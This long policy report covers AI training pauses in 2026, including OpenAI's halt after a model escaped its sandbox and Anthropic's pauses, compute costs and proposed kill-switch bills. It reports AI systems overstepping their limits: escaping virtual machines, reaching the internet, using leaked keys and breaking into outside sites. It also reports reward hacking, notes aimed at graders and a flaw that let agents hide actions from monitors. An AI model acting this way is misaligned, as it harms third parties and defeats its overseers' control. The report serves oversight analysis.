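OpenAI went further with the model that had escaped, deciding not to resume its training and planning a new run with additional improvements to its alignment. The invented company Larkfield, by contrast, continued from a saved checkpoint because the danger lay in what its model could do and the company had built better safeguards around it. When the problem is a habit that training may have reinforced over weeks, it is hard to know which checkpoint is early enough. A new run costs more but avoids having to guess.

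OpenAI dated the incident to 20 September in its statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), but some syndicated reports put it on 2 September. The 20 September date also fits the length of the pause, since OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and counted 11 days.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the pause on 25 September, five days after it began, and announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. For most of October, anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have thought that its best models were still idle.

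### Attacking the defences before restarting

Before the October restart, agents running on OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking skills tested the company's defences by attacking isolated copies of its research systems. OpenAI gave the agents code, details of how the systems worked, and goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary. This made the test harder for the defences than if the attackers had known nothing, but it was fair because a model in training might learn the same details over thousands of attempts.

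The agents also escaped from virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one) and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI had kept a few network connections for measurements, logging and authentication, and the agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

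During the pause, OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and reported flaws to the companies and volunteers who maintain the affected programs. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February but had not released a new version, because nobody then knew it was a security problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the maintainers published updates after OpenAI's disclosure. These updates also protected people with no connection to OpenAI.

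The Tribune quoted OpenAI as saying that, overall, it had found no way onto the internet that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. Routes that were difficult to use, or easy routes that the monitors would notice, could still exist. If an agent used an easy route, safety would depend on someone or something stopping the run after the alarm, the step that had failed on 20 September. OpenAI said that it had improved its shutdown systems before restarting. A good restart test would trigger that shutdown repeatedly, at night and under heavy load, and time how long the model's output took to end.

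Simulated attacks also can't show that no way out exists. Suppose there are ten serious weaknesses and each team of agents has an even chance of finding any one of them. One team would miss about five, and after four independent teams there would still be roughly a 48% chance that at least one weakness was undiscovered. Teams built from the same model are also likely to overlook the same things, so the real chance could be higher. This is a reason to keep attacking the systems after the restart, and OpenAI reserved substantial computing power to do so.

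Ajeya Cotra of METR raised a broader objection three weeks before the September escape. She called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents would be much more capable in six months and those with the same motivations would keep looking for holes, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). By her reasoning, containment can justify a restart only until the next model. The September escape supports her view because it happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its barriers.

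Containment is still useful because it gives a developer time to work on the model's behaviour. OpenAI's August plans included training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and improving the automatic scoring to discourage unsafe behaviour. OpenAI also applied these methods at more stages of RL. The methods are harder to test than a network barrier, since a model may behave well only because the test differs from the conditions in which it would cheat.

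### Training without the live internet

OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, without a live internet connection, in a copy of the web made of stored and indexed pages. A model can search, browse and use applications there, and can communicate only with agents it has permission to contact. This differs from "offline RL", which usually means learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, because OpenAI's models still make new attempts and receive scores for them.

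According to OpenAI, it had already built the offline copy by 20 September, and the model escaped from it. The October restart strengthened the barriers around the copy, although many news reports presented the copy as new.

The separation is also incomplete, because OpenAI's staff need some connections to operate and monitor the experiments, and the rule covers most but not all evaluations. OpenAI lists three kinds of barrier: sandboxes that limit what a model can do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If a model gets through one barrier, another may still stop it.

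Working offline is a drawback for OpenAI because it sells agents such as Dots, which browse websites and operate apps for their users, and a stored page is a poor substitute for a shop whose prices and buttons change. A model trained this way also first encounters the real web later, perhaps when employees begin to use it. The safety review between research and internal deployment becomes more important if it comes just before the model first goes online.

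OpenAI plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not describe those improvements. An open-ended restriction is safer than one with an arbitrary expiry date. But without a stated test, outsiders will not be able to tell whether OpenAI lifts the rule because safeguards have improved or because offline training has become inconvenient.

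### A safety case for a training run

In October, OpenAI said it had made large-scale simulated attacks part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long used them. For a training run, the argument might be that the model is unlikely to try to escape, that the barriers will probably hold if it does, and that monitors will notice a breach in time for the developer to stop it.

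Writing this down forces a developer to find the weakest step. Suppose Larkfield expects an agent to escape in 1% of its training runs, its monitors to miss 5% of escapes, and its shutdown to fail in 10% of the cases they catch. An uncontrolled escape would then occur in 0.145% of runs, or about one in 690. Perfect monitors would reduce that to one in 1,000, and a perfect shutdown to one in 2,000, so Larkfield should fix the shutdown first.

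The calculation is too optimistic if one ability can defeat several safeguards at once. A model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to hide, and its escapes would then be the ones monitors are most likely to miss. OpenAI similarly concluded from the breach that security controls must be independent of one another. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities in a safety case should therefore explain why the failures would not happen together.

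Whether such a document can restrain a developer depends on who reads it and what happens if they find it unconvincing. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The company says its new requirements slow down releases. The system would be stronger if an outside reviewer had to accept the argument before a halted run could resume, though a reviewer who needed a month would have made September's pause nearly three times as long.

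### What outsiders could check

Other companies started asking for details within days of the July disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, posted a call on 25 July for "radical transparency" from OpenAI. He wanted the company to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He told Fortune that following agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

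OpenAI answered that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report, but gave no date for it (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The report appeared on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced its RL pause and new rules. In covering that announcement, Fortune noted that it was hard to judge whether the measures were adequate without knowing what had gone wrong.

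OpenAI eventually published an unusually detailed timeline that included its own staff's mistakes, and the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour and published a separate report. The two organisations had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, which left them partly dependent on the kind of system they were investigating.

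In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood had also examined OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they disclosed that they had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

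That assurance covers weaknesses that affected production safeguards, so it might not cover a flaw that mattered only in research, where both escapes began. The review also took place too early to serve as an independent check on the October restart. It does show how outsiders can help, because a developer is likely to overlook a gap in the monitors when making its own safety case.

CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood examined how the agents had behaved and how well the safeguards worked, but they did not confirm that any training run had stopped. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statements about how long the RL pause lasted, how many workloads it affected, and whether the largest run would have been ready before 28 August. A company could describe an ordinary engineering delay as a safety pause and earn praise for it. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the cost and embarrassment of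 the summer make it unlikely, but the announcements alone are not enough to rule it out.

The reasons for a pause can be as hard to establish as its length. In August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, although it named the breach as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. OpenAI's incident report ties the September pause to the escape of 20 September, but readers could easily have mistaken the cause. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had used developer keys found online to access US Census Bureau data. There was also a report, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that agents apparently linked to the company had tried to break into an Education Department website.

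OpenAI has responded to the criticism mainly by disclosing more. It has published reports on individual cases of misbehaviour and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Some of those warnings came late. An agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

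Confirming a pause would take different evidence from investigating a breach. An outside evaluator would need the list of jobs from before the stop, Control Room's record of refused requests and the dates of saved checkpoints. If a run had stopped for 11 days, none of its checkpoints should be dated within that period. Electricity use would show little while OpenAI's machines stayed busy with other work. The evaluator could check the dates without seeing the weights or learning how the model works, and could publish the result without helping competitors or attackers.

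## July to December 2026: Anthropic's pauses, and what a delay costs

Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar. It was looking for similar behaviour, and found the three incidents of unauthorised access that it reported on 30 July. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

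### What stopped over the summer

In the three cases Anthropic found, an outside company's testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude's instructions said it had no connection. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company paused in response but doesn't give exact dates.

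| What Anthropic paused | For how long | State on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators' hacking tests of unreleased models | Not stated | Running again under new rules |
| Its own hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly | Running again with new safeguards |
| Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL running, some environments still paused |

An RL environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model practises. Anthropic paused only the riskier environments, so Nolan (2026) described the pause too broadly in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* when she wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models.

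During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for a model probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Under OpenAI's August rules, a run continued while staff investigated. Stopping the task first is safer if the classifier recognises the action. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes sessions of 10 to 34 hours in which models had access to outside systems, and even a slow automatic stop would have shortened those sessions.

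Anthropic had to change the same tool before using it in RL. If training rewards a model for every attempt that the classifier misses, the model may learn to evade the classifier rather than to behave. The changes were meant to reduce that incentive. Some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

Outside evaluators had to accept several conditions before resuming. Their tests normally run without internet access, and the model first tries to break out of the test environment under close supervision. Evaluators also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. They state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because falsely telling the model that there is no internet may lead it to treat real websites as part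 of the exercise.

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April, when it decided that its exposure to attacks was growing faster than its defences, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* presented the transfer as one of the changes that followed the incidents. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and RL, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The post doesn't list the criteria, so it is hard to tell how demanding they were.

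### Two earlier interruptions

Anthropic had already discarded three days of training in February, during the RL run for Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared and changed the environments. It lost only three days because staff caught the problem early, whereas OpenAI gave up a whole run in September.

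In April, Anthropic also froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it reinstated those only after repairs. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

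To test what such flaws can do, the company then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when the grader would reward it. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports pausing RL as well as evaluations after an incident, but it does not establish what caused the spring and summer incidents. Anthropic itself only hypothesizes that flawed environments caused them.

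### A training run that did not start

On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. No incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, pretraining would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then.

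A developer has two reasons to delay pretraining, even though it is less dangerous than RL while it is under way. The developer has to protect the weights from the first day they are worth stealing, and some alignment work has to come before training because it concerns the data. Anthropic was improving its pretraining data and, before using major new algorithms, checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor. Mathur reported that Anthropic had moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and that the company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also began replacing outside software with its own.

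Amodei wrote in a footnote that continuing smaller-scale research would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The company stopped the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays costly. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers had received an upgrade three weeks before they heard about the halt.

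### Forced pauses and planned ones

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) contrasted Anthropic's November decision with OpenAI's stop in September, which followed an escape. Planning ahead made Anthropic's delay much easier to organise, because the company had no run to interrupt and could find other work for its staff and chips in advance. OpenAI had to interrupt running jobs and work out what was safe to leave on.

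However, the criterion for ending a planned delay is less clear than for a pause after an escape. After an escape, a developer can at least check whether the same route still works. In January, Anthropic has to judge whether its security and alignment are good enough in general, and it has named no test that would decide this.

A planned delay is also harder to prove. Tech Trenches pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The dates of saved checkpoints could confirm that a run had stopped, but a run that has not begun has no checkpoints. An embedded evaluator could compare the October schedule for the company's chips with their actual use in November and December.

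Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The November delay was more deliberate than the summer ones, but outsiders could not have predicted it from any published rule, because in February Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause.

In the November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how the company would discover this. A promise to stop is weaker if it depends on the chief executive changing his mind than if it depends on a test result.

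### Fourteen days before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though they may use it for alignment, security and other safety work. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better successors, which then help build the next ones.

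METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Tech Trenches, METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of that was AI assisting researchers, and people still directed the work.

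The wait slows research only slightly because researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model makes them 10% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait loses them about 1.4 days of progress. Even a 90-day wait, the upper end of the period Amodei wants Congress to require, would lose them only nine days. If the new model were a far better researcher than its predecessor, they would lose more progress by waiting, but the wait would also be more valuable.

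Fourteen days is a short time to find hidden faults, given that the April incident went unnoticed for three months. Under the exemption, a model with a tendency to cheat or escape may also do so while working on security, perhaps with access to sensitive systems. "Safety research" can include work that also makes models more useful, such as a better method for making them follow instructions. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge where to draw the line. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic had not arranged for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a record of the jobs that used the new model.

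Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may get longer. The rule sets one useful precedent by applying automatically after training, even if nobody has found a danger.

### Who pays for the chips during a pause

Developers book computing power years ahead, so the bills arrive whether or not a planned run goes ahead. Anthropic disclosed many of its contracts on 26 October in its S-1, the prospectus that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) summarises the terms, and the largest agreements include these:

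| Supplier | Amount and term | If Anthropic needs less computing |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion, five-year leases | Rent stays due. Only a default ends the leases |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | The minimum stays due |
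| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | The minimum stays due |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Anthropic can leave only over an unrepaired breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Anthropic pays only for capacity delivered and accepted, but can leave only in limited cases |

With smaller suppliers included, the agreements total roughly $782 billion to $807 billion. Such a total is not a fixed debt, because it mixes minimum payments with upper limits and estimates, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). An earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus gave a narrower figure of at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

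Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that the Amazon contract includes a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum. If that minimum is spread evenly over ten years, six weeks of it comes to about $1.3 billion. Anthropic could skip six weeks of spending and owe nothing extra if it spent more later, unless the contract also sets minimums for shorter periods. A pause of a few years would be much harder to make up.

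Anthropic could not save much by cancelling any of these contracts during a six-week delay. Even the flexible SpaceXAI agreement requires twice that much notice, and its initial periods had not yet ended. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the monthly fee was due to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceXAI had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. At that rate, six weeks would cost about $4.3 billion.

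Suppliers have an interest in how long a pause lasts. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching certain levels of computing capacity. A pause could delay some of that money if it led Anthropic to take delivery of chips later. Google collects its minimum payment whether or not Anthropic trains anything, and it sells rival models that Anthropic's customers might switch to.

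OpenAI's position is harder to assess because its IPO filing was still confidential. It depends heavily on Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, went to Microsoft. OpenAI expected to share the costs of its $500 billion Stargate data centre plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. These figures show a large exposure but not whether OpenAI had to pay for chips that stood idle during its pauses.

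### Illustration: six weeks without the planned run

Chips reserved for training can be put to other uses during a pause. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes software that lets the company distribute work among several kinds of chip. A rough calculation, which applies invented shares to Anthropic's real totals, shows how much difference reusing the chips makes. It is not an estimate of what the November delay cost.

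Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $228 million a week. Suppose the postponed run would have used half of that, or about $115 million a week. Six weeks of that computing would cost $690 million. Suppose also that the finished model would raise revenue 10% above the third quarter's $16.8 billion, adding about $130 million a week. A six-week delay would then postpone $780 million in sales.

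In the first case, the chips sit idle. In the second, Anthropic uses 60% of them to serve customers, earning $2 for each dollar of computing, and the other 40% for safety research.

| | Chips idle | Chips moved |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of computing | -$690 million | -$690 million |
| Extra sales to existing customers | $0 | +$828 million |
| Postponed sales of the new model | -$780 million | -$780 million |
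| Total | -$1,470 million | -$642 million |
| Computing for safety research | None | $276 million's worth |

Anthropic owes the $690 million whether or not it delays the run. It counts as a cost of the delay because the run will need another six weeks of chips later, when Anthropic could have used them for something else.

Using the training chips to serve customers cuts the loss by more than half. The delay would cost nothing if the extra capacity earned about $3.55 per dollar of computing, roughly half the $6.80 or so that Anthropic averaged per dollar spent serving customers in the first half of the year. The extra capacity would probably earn less than that average, because Anthropic would have to find buyers for six weeks of capacity and pay fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Some training clusters may also be too isolated to serve the public, particularly those Anthropic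 built to protect its most sensitive weights.

The estimate for postponed sales is the least certain in the table. Anthropic earns most of the money later if customers wait for the model, but it may lose far more than $780 million if they sign long contracts with a competitor.

Anthropic could afford either loss. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the idle case would use about 1% of it. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy had promised to keep finances that could support a pause, but the company had dropped that promise by 2026.

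### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic first disclosed the delay publicly in its prospectus, five weeks before Amodei's essay. It told investors it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights against theft. Hindustan Times called this a pause in training, but the run had not started.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that these included the opposite danger, that models might develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safeguards in place.

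Tech Trenches reasonably said that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership, though both descriptions can be true. The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real than Anthropic's public statements are, because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors. The prospectus may also make future pauses easier, because shareholders who bought after such a warning will find it harder to complain that they weren't told.

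Impatient investors would struggle to end a pause because, according to Mowshowitz, one special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. That majority would protect reckless decisions from investors as well as cautious ones.

Investors can still sell their shares, and Anthropic's employee pay and fundraising depend on the share price. On the day of the announcement, the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. This is weak evidence that investors approve of delays, because a major index was adding the stock at the same time and some funds had to buy it. But the rise makes it hard to argue that a six-week delay necessarily scares investors.

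Mowshowitz read the prospectus as ruling out any broader slowdown by Anthropic alone. He also noted that the company expected to fall behind its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. Investors have therefore bought shares in a company whose plan depends on AI-accelerated research, which the 14-day wait is meant to slow. If the wait began to set Anthropic back by months instead of days, that conflict would become much harder to manage.

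### What rivals did in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported Google's claim that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Coding is one of Anthropic's most important markets, so a rival's lead there could hurt the company even if it lasted only a few months.

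Anthropic was selling recent models while Google moved ahead. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and the newest versions of Fable and Mythos were three weeks old when Amodei announced the delay. Postponing a pretraining run affects sales only from the time the resulting model would have been released. The competitive harm from the November decision will therefore not be visible before 2027, and even then it will be hard to separate from the effects of other causes. For example, Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, before the delay could have had any effect. Mowshowitz attributed this mainly to rivals having better models at the time.

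Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead if its nearest rival were three months behind, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese developer six to twelve months behind.

He gave an earlier example in October, writing that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay was nearly three times as long, and the company could have sold the model, which was already finished.

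A delay by one company also does little to slow the field. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears in a country or the world. By that definition, Anthropic's delay slows the frontier only if Anthropic would otherwise have reached the next level first, and only until the second-fastest developer reaches it. The delay can still make Anthropic's own model safer.

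### Whether a paused developer catches up

A common objection to pauses is that they gain little time. Chips keep arriving and researchers keep having ideas, so a developer that restarts may soon be about where it would have been anyway. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this stored-up potential an overhang. It describes two simple models of what happens after a pause:

- **Catch-up:** the developer returns to the level it would have reached without stopping, so there is a burst of very fast progress.
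- **Resumed rate:** progress continues at its old speed, so a six-week pause makes every later model six weeks late.

AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere between them. If a developer recovers a third of the time lost in a six-week pause, or two weeks, later models arrive four weeks late. To recover those two weeks over the next twelve, the developer would have to progress about 17% faster than usual. To recover all six, it would have to progress 50% faster, which would leave less time to study each new model.

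Anthropic could make up some of the delay by using new chips. Suppose the postponed run would have taken 90 days on the chips Anthropic had in November, and that it has a third more by January. If the run can use them all efficiently, it would take 67 or 68 days, which recovers more than half of the six-week delay. Amodei's footnote suggests that Anthropic expects to recover less than that.

The argument holds only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. A limit that rises gradually releases the stored potential bit by bit, and a permanent one never releases it. The argument also assumes that a developer can make a much larger jump than usual without the practice that smaller steps would have provided. AI Impacts doubts this, because a training run goes better when engineers have recently completed one a tenth of the size.

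New models normally speed up a developer's progress by attracting customers, investors and researchers, and by helping with the research itself. A pause also reduces these benefits, which makes full recovery less likely. Delaying pretraining disrupts more of them than delaying a release, because a developer that withholds a finished model still learns from training it and can use it for research.

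The claim that a developer will catch up quickly after a pause is hard to reconcile with the claim that it will lose its lead for good, though people who oppose a pause sometimes make both. The easier it is to catch up, the less time the pause gains and the less of its lead the developer loses. Both claims could be partly true if the developer loses some ground and then rushes to recover it, which may be the worst outcome for safety.

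AI Impacts argues that safety researchers gain more from an extra month when models are close to being very dangerous, because they can study better models and see the problems more clearly. A pause that comes too early could therefore be harmful if it leads to a rush through the most dangerous stage.

*AI breakout time* designs an enforceable pause around how quickly a developer could catch up. It borrows from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Inspectors of an AI pause would care less about whether a developer had stopped than about how soon it could pass the agreed limit if it started again. A developer with a secure copy of its latest checkpoint and a full data centre could do so very soon.

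The overhang argument is strongest against pauses meant to give the wider world more time, because catching up quickly afterward removes that extra time. The argument is weaker when a developer pauses to finish a specific task. If Anthropic secures its clusters before pretraining begins, the weights will be harder to steal even if the model is ready on its original date.

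## July to December 2026: proposals for a legal power to pause or slow development

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,000 of them signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project.

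The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, a more modest demand than a slowdown. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, theirs did not specify how long a pause would last or the model size above which it would apply. It also did not specify who would decide when to use the tools. The signatories were harder to dismiss than those of 2023 because they worked for the companies that would have to slow down. But they could not commit their employers to anything, and their letter contained no legal text for Congress to vote on.

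### Two bills that would let the government order a stop

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill among lawmakers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes the draft's terms, based on a copy that Politico obtained.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October draft |
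|---|---|---|
| Who orders a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Required finding | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage |
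| Length of the stop | No limit | No limit reported |
| Chance to object | After the order | In court, before the order |
| Status | In a House committee in late November | A private draft in early November |

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model's inference, end or suspend users' access and shut the model down. The company would carry out an order itself, and officials would then check that it had, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The government would therefore not hold a switch. The bill borrows the term "deployment corrections" from the field and directs the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

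A covered incident can be any of four things, provided that it happens outside structured testing:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights.

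The last item is so broad that an agent that deletes a customer's files to finish a task faster could arguably meet it. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The bill is narrow in other ways. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The testing that the bill exempts is mainly red-teaming, which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment, and the department could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. Congress could resolve the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

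The bill may also miss new models. It applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, but only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means one particular model, a model in its first year on sale would be exempt. The bill also covers training poorly. An order to stop inference would halt reinforcement learning but not pretraining, and a partly trained model may not yet count as a developed system. The department could correct some of this because the bill lets it update the definitions every year.

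Under the bill, a company that receives an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days. The bill would be an improvement on what happened in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 without stated criteria or a hearing. However, the bill sets no expiry date for orders, and a company could lose weeks of business before winning its case.

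A company that defies an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter, so the fine would be about 11% of its revenue. A company might pay that for a while to keep its best model running. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat than the fine.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee.

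Under Anthropic's October draft, independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the developers, would periodically assess the companies and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control would have to report it within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a judge to intervene.

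This draft would let the government act before anyone is hurt. The Kill Switch Act allows that only if the model has already misbehaved. But the draft's "imminent" standard is hard to meet. The jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 order would almost certainly not have met it, since Anthropic had shown that weaker models could write the same exploit code. A model that makes designing a pathogen somewhat easier over the next two years might not meet it either.

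The draft would also prohibit every other federal agency from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own authority. Business Today describes the Commerce Department's power as covering release and deployment. If the final text kept both provisions, there could be no federal agency able to halt a dangerous training run.

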